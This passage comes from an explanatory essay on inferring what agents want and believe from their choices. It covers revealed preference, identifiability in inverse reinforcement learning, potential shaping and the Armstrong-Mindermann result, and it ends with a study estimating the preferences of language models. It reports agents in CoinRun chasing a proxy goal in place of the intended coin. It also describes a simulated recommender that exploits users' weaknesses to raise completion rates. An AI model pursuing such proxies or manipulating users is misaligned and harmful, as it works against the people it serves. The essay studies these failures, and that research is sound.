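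The trained controller may also get less reward than it could. Suppose it has a rain gauge and a soil sensor, and that in training the soil was dry at dawn exactly when the gauge was. "Open if the gauge is dry" and "open if the soil is dry" then earned the same reward every night, so the controller could have learned either rule, and we can't tell which from the training reward alone. One night there is no rain, but a neighbour's sprinkler wets the beds. A controller that follows the gauge opens the valve and gets B, which would earn 0.6, while one that follows the soil sensor leaves the valve shut and gets A, which would earn 1.

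Training could also produce a controller that predicts the results of its acts and scores them, as the neighbour's does. Its score might match the reward, or it might match something that was correlated with the reward in training, such as a "damp" reading from the soil sensor. In the second case, the controller might give an equally high score when the sensor is in a glass of water. As in Kenton and colleagues' point about thermostats, the reward is better described as the utility function of the controller and its training process together.

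## Which utility functions fit the same choices when the chooser makes no mistakes?

We couldn't tell from the trained valve controller's record whether the controller followed the rain gauge or the soil sensor. An observer inferring a utility function from choices has a similar difficulty, even if the chooser makes no mistakes and has no false beliefs. The observer sees only which of the available options the chooser picked, and several utility functions would usually have led to the same choices. A utility function is identifiable if the data rule out every other candidate, except those that differ from it only in ways that don't matter, such as a rescaling.

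### Two shopping trips

Economists were the first to face this problem. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy, hoping to free it "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted in the economist Alan Isaac's lecture notes). His consistency condition is that if a shopper buys bundle X when she could have afforded bundle Y, she never buys Y when she could have afforded X.

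Suppose the gardener and her neighbour each spend $9 a week on compost and bark, and the shop will sell part of a sack. The prices swap over between the weeks:

| | Week 1 (compost $2, bark $1) | Week 2 (compost $1, bark $2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener | 4 compost, 1 bark | 9 compost, no bark |
| Neighbour | 4 compost, 1 bark | 1 compost, 4 bark |

The gardener's choices pass the test. In week 2 she could have repeated her week 1 purchase for $6, so she prefers nine sacks of compost to four sacks of compost and one of bark. Nine sacks of compost would have cost $18 in week 1, so her earlier purchase doesn't contradict this preference.

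The neighbour fails the test. Each week he could have bought the other week's bundle for $6, so his choices imply that he prefers each bundle to the other. No utility function fits his purchases, unless his tastes changed between the weeks or he sometimes prefers having less.

With more purchases, we also have to look for longer preference cycles. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that some utility function on which more of any good is better fits a finite list of purchases if and only if the list contains no such cycle. (At least one rejected bundle in the cycle must have been strictly cheaper than the one the shopper bought.) Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, prove the theorem by building the function. For each purchase t, they find a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, roughly the value of an extra dollar in that week, such that for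 every pair of purchases

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s in week t − amount spent in week t).

For the gardener, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ + 9λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. If we set both λs to 1 and u₁ to 0, u₂ can be anything from 3 to 9. For the neighbour, it requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂, so each utility would have to be lower than the other, which is impossible.

The theorem needs the assumption that more is better. Without it, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any purchases.

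Passing the test does not mean that we know the shopper's utility function. Both of these fit the gardener's purchases:

u = 2 × compost + bark

u = compost + ln(1 + bark)

Now suppose the shop charges $2.50 for compost and $1 for bark. A gardener with the linear function would buy nine sacks of bark and no compost. One with the logarithmic function would buy three sacks of compost and one and a half of bark.

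### A mouse in two rooms

Shopping trips are separate choices, but many agents act in sequences, where each act affects which options come next. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer infers a reward function, which scores each step, from such an agent's behavior. An agent that makes no mistakes follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

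Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out which reward functions make a given policy the best one. A reward that is the same at every step always qualifies, because all policies then earn the same total, so any policy is optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. But an agent may only slightly prefer what it does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the related objection that such methods require the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a fixed margin.

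Ruling out constant rewards still leaves many candidates. Suppose a mouse lives in two rooms, and at each step it can stay where it is or go through the door. It finds cheese whenever it ends a step in the right-hand room, so the reward R is 1 for those steps and 0 for the others. Let γ be 0.9. Now give each room an arbitrary number, say P(left) = 10 and P(right) = 0, and define a new reward function

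R' = R + γP(s') − P(s),

where s is the room at the start of the step and s' the room at the end.

| Step | R | R' |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 + 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Left to right | 1 | 1 + 0 − 10 = −9 |
| Stay right | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Right to left | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |

R' seems to describe a mouse that hates leaving the left-hand room and loves going back. Yet a mouse that starts on the left would rank its plans in the same order on either function:

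| Plan | Total of R | Total of R' |
|---|---|---|
| Go right and stay there | 10 | 0 |
| Change rooms at every step | 5.26 | −4.74 |
| Stay left | 0 | −10 |

Every total falls by exactly 10, because the added terms cancel:

(γP(s₁) − P(s₀)) + γ(γP(s₂) − P(s₁)) + γ²(γP(s₃) − P(s₂)) + … = −P(s₀).

The mouse loses at the next step whatever it gains by entering a room. Only the number for its starting room remains in the total, and the mouse can't change where it started.

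This change to the rewards is called potential shaping. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that it preserves the best policy in every environment. Apart from positive rescaling, no other change is guaranteed to do so.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, asked which reward functions would still fit unlimited data of one kind from one environment. In the table, a "run" is a complete sequence of states and acts. The noisy choosers pick better options more often, following a known rule of the kind described earlier.

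| Data | Changes to the reward function that we couldn't detect |
|---|---|
| The best acts in every state | Anything that keeps the same acts best in this environment |
| How often a noisy chooser takes each act | Potential shaping; redistribution among an act's possible results |
| Error-free choices between lotteries over runs | Positive rescaling; shaping with the same P for every starting state; any change for steps that never occur |
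| Noisy choices between runs | As for lotteries, but without rescaling |
| Noisy choices between parts of runs | Only changes for impossible steps |

We learn least about the rewards when we know only which acts are best. We can give each state any long-run value we like, set the rewards so that the best acts achieve exactly that value, and make every other act worse by any amount.

We learn most from choices between parts of runs because they separate a step from what follows it. If we could ask the mouse to compare a single step from left to right with a single step of staying right, we would detect the shaping, because the two steps are equally good on R but differ by 10 on R'.

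Redistribution changes the rewards for an act's different results but keeps their average the same. The mouse on ice slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. If the cheese is now always on the right, choosing right is worth 0.75 on average and choosing left 0.25. A second mouse likes cheese only after choosing left. When it chooses right, it gets 3 for slipping and nothing for staying on its feet, which also averages 0.75.

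On this ice the two mice behave identically. If they start to slip three-quarters of the time, the cheese-lover should switch to left, which is now worth 0.75 to it, while right is worth 0.25. The other mouse should keep choosing right, which is now worth 2.25 to it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on both the act and its result, fitting the old environment perfectly puts no limit on the average rewards wherever acts work differently in the new one. For any averages we choose there, some reward function produces them and still fits the old environment. We can exclude the mouse that enjoys slipping by assuming that utility depends only on the outcome, here the mouse's final position. This assumption is natural, but the mouse's choices on the original ice don't support it.

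Behaviour determines rewards only up to potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result both to machine learning researchers and to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite lists of states to more general ones, such as continuous positions. As in the finite case, behaviour reveals nothing about rewards in situations that the agent never reaches.

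### Impatient mice and sticking doors

We can show that R' is false by watching a less patient mouse with the same tastes, one with γ = 0.5. Under R, going right and staying there is worth 2 and staying left is worth 0, so the mouse goes right. Under R', which we built for γ = 0.9, going right is worth −9 + 0.5 × 2 = −8 and staying left is worth −2, so the mouse would stay left.

Changing the environment can also help tell utility functions apart. Suppose someone proposes that the mouse loses 9 for *trying* the door from the left, whether or not it gets through. While the door always opens, this proposal makes the same predictions as R'. If the door starts sticking nine times in ten, a mouse that simply wants cheese should keep trying, but a mouse that loses 9 at every attempt should stay left, because staying is worth −10 and trying until it gets through is worth about −43.

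Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove how much we can learn this way. Their agent receives a bonus for varying its acts, so it randomises on purpose, taking every act sometimes and better acts more often. With n states and k acts, there are n × k rewards to find. The agent's frequencies add up to 1 in each state, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent numbers and leave n numbers free. For the mouse in two rooms, two of the four numbers remain free.

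If we watch two such agents that have the same rewards but different discount factors or sufficiently different environments, we can recover the rewards up to an added constant. We would learn less from agents that always take the best act, because their choices show which act is best but not how much better it is than the others.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces "sufficiently different" with an exact condition that we can check by calculating the rank of a matrix. By this condition, two discount factors are enough only if the available acts differ enough in where they lead. Two are enough for the mouse, and were enough in a simulated grid of 100 squares.

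No number of agents is enough to single out one utility function when some variable, such as the weather, develops regardless of what anyone does. A bonus for every rainy day doesn't change the gardener's choices in any environment where she can't affect the rain.

These results also assume that the agent discounts by the same factor at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier work on identifiability shares this assumption, although some agents may discount differently.

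### Outcomes that always come together

If a single cause sets two variables together, an observer never sees the agent choose between them. A well-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. The program that generated the training levels always put the coin at the far right, so getting the coin and getting to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

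Counting coins can hide this, because a player running to the right will often hit the coin by accident and seem to be trying to get it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could be due to skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The remedy is to change the coin's position without changing anything else in the level. Langosco and colleagues found that agents went for the coin much more reliably when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

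"Getting to the end" was ambiguous because every level ended in a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall or just heading right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it kept running straight on. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall. The critic's values therefore didn't match the agent's behaviour, and it would have been wrong to treat them as the agent's utility function.

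The same can happen with an object's appearance. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), call it "experimental" unidentifiability when two functions predict the same choices in every situation we have observed but different choices elsewhere. They call it "representational" unidentifiability when the functions describe the same preferences in different ways, as when one is a rescaling of the other. An observer who can choose the environments can remove the experimental kind, and the number of environments needs to grow only in proportion to log(d/ε) to find the rewards of d states to within an error of ε.

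### A forecast the observer can't see

Observers can also misjudge a chooser who knows something they don't. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days, and a woman reads a forecast that is always right. Getting wet is worth −10 to her and carrying an umbrella −1, so she takes the umbrella exactly when rain is forecast. A man across the street, who doesn't know about the forecast, sees her leave home under the same grey sky every morning, with an umbrella about three times in ten.

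She never makes mistakes, and she cares a great deal about having the umbrella when it rains. But if he assumes she makes no mistakes, he has to conclude that she is indifferent between taking it and leaving it at home, because only an indifferent chooser would do different things in the same situation. If he fits the noisy choice rule instead, he will conclude that she would rather leave it at home but often slips up.

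His mistake will show if the forecasts stop. Leaving the umbrella at home is then worth 0.3 × (−10) = −3 and taking it is worth −1, so she will take it every day, but he will still expect her to take it only three days in ten.

His causal influence diagram leaves out the information link from the forecast to her decision. He could find evidence of the link by recording the weather later in the day. She has the umbrella on every wet day and no dry ones, and since umbrellas don't cause rain, she probably has some way of knowing when it will rain. Someone who watched the gardener's valve without knowing about the rain gauge could make the same mistake and correct it the same way.

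### Predicting choices without finding the utility function

Often we only want to know what an agent will do next. For that purpose, as Skalse and colleagues point out, an ambiguity does no harm if all the functions that fit the data make the same prediction. Whether they do depends on what is about to change:

| What we can't tell | When it makes our predictions unreliable |
|---|---|
| The scale of the utilities | Never, if the agent makes no mistakes |
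| Whether every step earns an extra constant | When the agent can end the run early |
| Whether potential shaping has altered the rewards | When the discount factor changes |
| How rewards are divided among an act's results | When the results become more or less likely |
| Whether the agent likes rain | When it can influence the weather |
| Whether it wants the coin or the end of the level | When the coin moves |
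| Whether it is indifferent or has hidden information | When that information changes or stops |

Rolland and colleagues tested how well researchers can predict behavior without identifying the agents' rewards. In one simulation, agents crossed a grid while wind pushed them an extra square at each step. The researchers could not have identified the rewards, however many agents they watched. But after they watched four agents in different wind conditions, every reward function that fit the agents' behavior gave the right policy for any new pattern of wind.

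They found the same in a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. From the behaviour of firms at two low levels of volatility, they could predict the best investments at 15 times the higher level. By assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could also recover the exact weights. That assumption came from economic theory, and the firm's behaviour alone would not have justified it.

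Prediction is harder when the environment includes another agent. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies games in which a follower responds to another player's policy. An observer who sees only one fixed pair of policies may be unable to recover the follower's exact rewards, so the paper aims instead to find rewards that would make a follower respond at least approximately as the real one would. A single pair of policies can be too little even for this weaker goal, because the follower may respond quite differently to another policy.

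## What can be inferred when the chooser's beliefs and errors are unknown?

The man across the street misread the woman with the umbrella because she knew something he didn't. Her beliefs were true and she acted sensibly on them, but most choosers are sometimes wrong about the world and sometimes act badly on what they believe. An observer then has to infer what they want, what they believe and how they decide, all from the same record of choices.

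### The mouse that hates cheese

The mouse on ice ends up where it chose to go with probability 0.75. If we see it choose the right-hand square every time, at least three explanations fit. Most obviously, it may want the cheese and think the cheese is probably on the right. It may instead be disgusted by cheese, with utility 1 for a square without cheese and 0 for a square with it, and think the cheese is probably on the left. Or it may want the cheese, think it is on the left, and believe that it slips three times in four.

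| What the mouse wants | Chance of cheese on the right, in its view | Chance of slipping, in its view | Value of going right | Value of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 | 0.30 |
| No cheese | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cheese | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.70 | 0.30 |

All three mice go right. Their expected utilities are also identical, so under the noisy choice rule they would make mistakes equally often.

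We could separate the first two by letting the mouse see the cheese before it chooses. Experience might also separate them. If the cheese really is on the right nine times in ten, a mouse that hates cheese will keep running into it and should learn to go left. But both tests work only if the mouse takes in the evidence and acts sensibly on it.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the observer knows the chooser's beliefs and errors. They divide the chooser into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the chooser's reasoning, biases and errors. They also assume that the observer knows what the chooser would do in every situation, which no real observer does.

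Suppose the mouse can now see the cheese and always heads for it. At least three pairs of planner and reward fit:

- a rational planner with a reward for cheese
- an anti-rational planner, which always picks the act with the lowest expected reward, and a penalty for cheese
- a planner that heads for the cheese whatever the reward function is, and a reward of zero for everything

The first two mice behave alike in every environment, because minimising a reward function that penalises cheese is the same as maximising one that rewards it. We therefore can't tell them apart by moving the cheese or changing the ice, although watching an agent in more environments removed much of the ambiguity about a perfect chooser.

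Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the policy. Results like this, which show that without assumptions the data give no reason to prefer one answer to another, are called no-free-lunch theorems.

Which pair is true doesn't matter for predicting what the mouse will do, but it does matter if we want to help the mouse or improve its reasoning. A mouse that hates cheese and always chooses what it likes least would start avoiding cheese if we repaired its planner.

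Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. The better a plan does on a reward function, the worse it does on that function's negative, so its two losses add up to the gap between the best and worst plans. At least one of the losses must be half that gap or more. If we toss a coin to decide whether to give the mouse cheese, we lose exactly half the largest possible loss on average, whichever mouse we have.

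### Does it help to prefer simple explanations?

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually cope by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. They argue that this preference doesn't pick out the true pair:

1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore also a program for the policy, once we add a line or two. So no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
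2. Starting from the policy, a few lines are enough to build absurd pairs. One consists of a planner that ignores its reward, plus a reward of zero. Another gives 1 for doing whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, as we did for the twitching robot, and adds a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward. These pairs are therefore among the shortest.
3. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.
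4. For a human being, the true pair is probably much longer than the shortest one.

The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail an accurate account of human error would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A true account of someone's planner would have to settle all this, and the policy alone doesn't provide enough information to do so.

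The other steps depend on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages with the mild requirement that basic operations, such as changing a sign or picking the largest number, have short programs. Even then, lengths are comparable only up to some fixed margin. The whole policy of the gardener's home-made valve fits on one line, so this margin could easily exceed the differences we care about. The argument is stronger for people and large neural networks, whose policies take far longer to write down.

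The conjecture also looks weaker for some machines than for people. The shortest description of all the moves of a traditional chess program may well be the program itself, with its search and its score, which would put the true pair among the simplest. But we still couldn't use simplicity to determine whether the program seeks high scores, or seeks high scores on a reversed scale and always fails to get them. The third step is therefore enough to show that simplicity doesn't single out the right answer, and we need the conjecture only for the stronger claim that simplicity favours the wrong one.

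Measuring simplicity differently doesn't solve the problem. If we also count running time, the planner that ignores its reward is as fast as the policy. If we count only the length of the reward, the simplest choice is a reward that is always zero. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, as some people have suggested, also fails, because we can meet that requirement by using one absurd pair in some situations and the other in the rest.

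### What the observer has to assume

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or planners that nobody could have learned from behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. Gorman and Armstrong think a full list would be far too complex to write by hand.

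A simulation shows what can happen when a recommender exploits users' errors instead of serving their preferences. The simulated users are more likely to finish a video if it suits their preferences, but also if it uses tricks, such as cliffhangers, that exploit their weaknesses. A recommender given both the preferences and the weaknesses, and designed only to get videos finished, had about 77 per cent of its videos finished. On average, each recommendation left users 2.4 points worse off than doing something else. A recommender that chose what users would most enjoy had only 46 per cent of its videos finished, but users gained about 3 points. Anyone who took the first recommender's high completion rate as evidence of what users wanted would wrongly conclude that its recommendations made them better off.

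A less ambitious approach is to model particular biases. Suppose a woman values a reward r that is t steps away at r/(1 + t). Lunch at a café is worth 10 to her, and a biscuit from a bakery is worth 4. When she leaves home, the bakery is three steps away and the café five, so the biscuit is worth 4/4 = 1 and lunch 10/6 = 1.67. She sets out for lunch. At the bakery door, the biscuit is worth 4 and lunch, now two steps away, is worth only 10/3 = 3.33, so she buys the biscuit.

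If she does this twenty days running, an observer who expects only random slips will be almost certain that she prefers biscuits. But if she had to place a binding order before leaving home, she would order lunch. Neither random slips nor discounting by the same factor at every step explains that reversal. In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman used this kind of evidence to infer people's preferences and biases together, including discounting that produces such reversals. Their method can find only the biases the researchers included, so no behaviour could lead it to infer an anti-rational planner, which they left out.

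We may know some of a machine planner's limits, such as how far ahead a chess program searches, and can then allow for them. Some researchers hope to explain human biases in a similar way, as the best use of limited computation. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this seems extremely difficult in practice, and that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

We can also look inside a machine. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats anything he could plausibly hold except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because his confidence suggests he has the tens.

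If Alice were a program, we could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are good or when they are bad. This would tell us what she wants if the variable labelled "chance of winning" does represent that chance. To confirm that it does, we would have to check how the variable responds to the cards and how it affects her play.

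### What a wrong planner does to the answer

If an observer has to assume a planner, it is useful to know how much a wrong assumption would affect the inferred reward function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) considers an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward function that fits perfectly under the assumed planner. The paper then compares this reward function with the true one, examining whether the two have the same best policies and whether they rank all policies in the same order.

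| Assumed planner | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best act | None | None; even the correct planner doesn't fix the ranking |
| Noisy choice rule | Any, if the chooser takes every act sometimes and the best acts most often | Only a wrong value for the reliability parameter |
| Receives a bonus for varying its acts | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

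This gives researchers a reason to prefer the noisy choice rule even when they doubt that its exact curve is right. The example of the woman outside the bakery shows the rule's limits, because the act she chooses most often is a mistake.

A mistake about the discount factor is more dangerous. Suppose a mouse can have a crumb worth 1 now or cheese worth 1.5 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the cheese is worth 0.75 now, which is 0.25 less than the crumb. An observer who knows the mouse's reliability can infer this gap from its choices. But if he thinks the discount factor is 0.9, he will solve 1 − 0.9c = 0.25 for the cheese's value, c, and get about 0.83. He will then expect the mouse to take the crumb when both are available at once, but it will take the cheese.

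Skalse and Abate prove that, under any of the standard planners, assuming the wrong discount factor can lead to inferring a reward function with the wrong best policies, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same is true of assuming the wrong model of how actions lead to results. They stress that their standard is strict, since the inferred reward must have exactly the same best policies as the true one. If the assumed discount factor is nearly right, the inferred reward should usually lead to similar behaviour, though they don't prove this.

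### Inferring beliefs from known utilities

So far we have tried to find out what an agent wants. We can also assume we know what it wants and use its behaviour to learn about its beliefs.

Suppose muddy feet lower the gardener's utility by 10 and wearing boots lowers it by 1, so she wears boots whenever she thinks the chance of mud on the path is above 0.1. To find out whether she thinks the valve makes the path muddy, we tell her that with probability q someone will lay boards that keep the path dry, and that otherwise someone will set the valve open. Then we raise q until she leaves her boots at home.

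Suppose she changes her mind at q = 0.8. The chance of mud is then 0.2 times the chance she gives to mud when the valve is open. This must equal 0.1, so she thinks an open valve makes mud with probability 0.5. When we repeat the test with the valve set shut, she changes her mind at q = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.2. In her causal model, opening the valve therefore raises the chance of mud from 0.2 to 0.5.

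*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) generalizes this method into a theorem. It applies when the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, just as the gardener's boots don't affect the mud, and when the best decision depends on what the environment is like. If we know the agent's best policy under every mixture of a large class of interventions, we can almost always recover the whole causal graph of the variables that influence its utility, along with their probabilities. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how much another fluctuates but not its average, and only the average matters for the decision.

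We can infer something about an agent's beliefs even if its choices aren't perfect. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy. If the gardener's regret can be as high as 0.2, she might change her mind anywhere between a 0.08 and a 0.12 chance of mud. We then know only that she gives mud a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 with the valve open, and between 0.16 and 0.24 with it shut. These ranges don't overlap, so we can still tell that she thinks the valve matters. At a regret of 0.5 the ranges would be 0.25 to 0.75 and 0.1 to 0.3, which overlap, so we could no longer tell. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to regret when regret is small, and that weak causal links are the first to be lost.

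"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" concludes that any agent that adapts well to enough changes must have learned an approximate causal model. Its example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a new treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem also applies to a medical AI, however its developers trained it. Here, "learned" means that we can work out the causal model from the agent's policy, which doesn't imply that we would find a separate model stored inside the agent.

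The theorem doesn't cover the mouse, whose choice affects where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to extend it to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

The method also depends on knowing the utilities. If we assume that a mouse wants cheese, and it finds cheese after every change we announce, we will conclude that its beliefs are accurate. A mouse that hates cheese could behave the same way, but only if it took every announcement to mean the opposite. That is much less plausible than a single false belief about where the cheese is. Testing an agent under many changes can therefore make a strange explanation implausible, but can't rule it out.

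### Predicting an agent in a new setting

We usually can't test an agent under every possible change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can predict about an agent from its behaviour in one familiar environment. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see the utility it gets, and that the agent is "grounded", meaning it has correct beliefs about what each decision leads to in that environment.

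In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. The patients' blood pressure is either 0 or 1, and the system's goal is for them to be healthy.

| | Blood pressure 1, healthy | Blood pressure 1, ill | Blood pressure 0, healthy | Blood pressure 0, ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% |

Treatment 1 is better here, so the system chooses it. A hospital wants to use the system for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

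Through its effect on the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 raises the healthy share of the whole group by 20 percentage points. The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond once the drug changed their blood pressure. In the system's causal model, treatment 1 might do better for all of them or worse for all of them. The overall advantage of treatment 1 in that model could therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so we can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

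If 90 per cent of the patients had had a blood pressure of 1, with the same advantage of 0.2 among them, the range would be 0.1 to 0.3, so we could be sure that the system would choose treatment 1. An observer can make firm predictions when the new setting resembles situations that were common in the old one. Data from several environments can narrow the range further.

Bellot and colleagues then relax their assumptions. If the system's beliefs about the familiar environment can be off by up to 0.1, its advantage for treatment 1 could be as low as about −0.55. If it pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with ours at least 90 per cent of the time when our measure shows a healthy patient, the lower limit is −0.64. If we know nothing about how its idea of health relates to ours, the lower limit is −1, the lowest possible value, and we can infer nothing from its past behaviour. The same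 is true if we tell the system that something about blood pressure will change but not what.

Even in the familiar environment, behaviour doesn't reveal some beliefs. Bellot and colleagues prove that it can't show whether a system thinks its decision would have been equally good for the same person had they belonged to a different group, such as another sex. Every pattern of behaviour could come from a system that thinks so or from one that doesn't.

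### Estimating preferences and errors together in language models

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate both at once for three language models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner. In every round it received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10:

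- In the *public goods game*, it chose how many tokens to contribute. Contributions raised the players' total earnings but cost the contributor.
- In the *collective-risk game*, both players risked losing part of their tokens if they contributed too little between them.
- In the *common-pool game*, it chose how much to take from a shared stock, which could collapse.

Choices also helped or harmed an environmental outcome that earned no tokens. With X for the model's own earnings, Y for the partner's and E for the environment, the assumed utility is, apart from a fixed scale,

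U = m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − e × |X − Y| + g × E.

Here m is the weight on money, a is the partner's share of that weight, e is dislike of inequality (or liking, if negative) and g is concern for the environment. The absolute values of m, e and g add up to 1.

A low contribution could mean that the model doesn't care about its partner, but also that it didn't think ahead. The study therefore adds five parameters for how the model decides: how reliably it picks better acts, how much it discounts later rounds, how often it looks only one step ahead (ω), how strongly it tends to repeat its last act, and how often it lapses into choosing at random (ε). The probability of an act is

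P(act) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(act when planning to the end) + ω × P(act when looking one step ahead)] + ε/11.

The researchers then used Bayesian inference to find which combinations of preferences and errors best explained the choices, starting from a mild assumption that the models plan well. They ran 500 scenarios per game and repeated 100 of them ten times, which helped show how much of the variation was noise.

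Each model was also given 24 personas with different priorities, such as caring only about the environment. The estimated weights correlated strongly with the assigned priorities (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game) but did not match them exactly. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the common-pool game.

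The full version, which estimated preferences and allowed for errors, predicted choices in new scenarios better than a version that estimated preferences but assumed near-perfect planning. It also beat a version that allowed for errors but took the persona's priorities as given. Estimates from one game, applied unchanged to another, usually predicted choices at least as accurately as a model of a perfect planner with the persona's intended priorities.

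Without a persona, the models seemed to have different preferences in different tasks. The researchers gave them ten established tests and five new ones, all involving one-off choices such as dividing money with someone else. From these choices, they estimated that the models gave about equal weight to their own and the other person's earnings. In the games, the partner's share was close to zero. Poor planning can't fully explain the difference, because in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models still earned more for themselves than their one-off choices predicted.

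Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown a unique way to separate preferences from decision-making. Their equations don't allow the reliability parameter or the weights on money and the environment to be negative, which rules out in advance Armstrong and Mindermann's pairing of a reversed planner with a reversed utility function. That pair would predict the same choices in every game, so better predictions don't justify excluding it. The exclusion is a normative assumption, though few people would dispute it.

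To account for beliefs, the researchers told each model the rule its partner would follow and used the same rule in their calculations. This works only if the model understood the rule and expected the partner to follow it. With an unknown or adaptable partner, a model's mistaken expectation could look like selfishness. The study also used only one wording for each game and each persona, so it doesn't show whether different wording would change the estimates.

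## How can experiments show that a system acts for the sake of an outcome?

A rock stuck in a drainpipe isn't there in order to stop the water, even if it is exactly the right size to do so. Yet a utility function that gives 1 for a blocked pipe and 0 for a flowing one fits the rock perfectly. We can't reject this description with methods for inferring utilities from choices, because using them means assuming that the system has a utility function.

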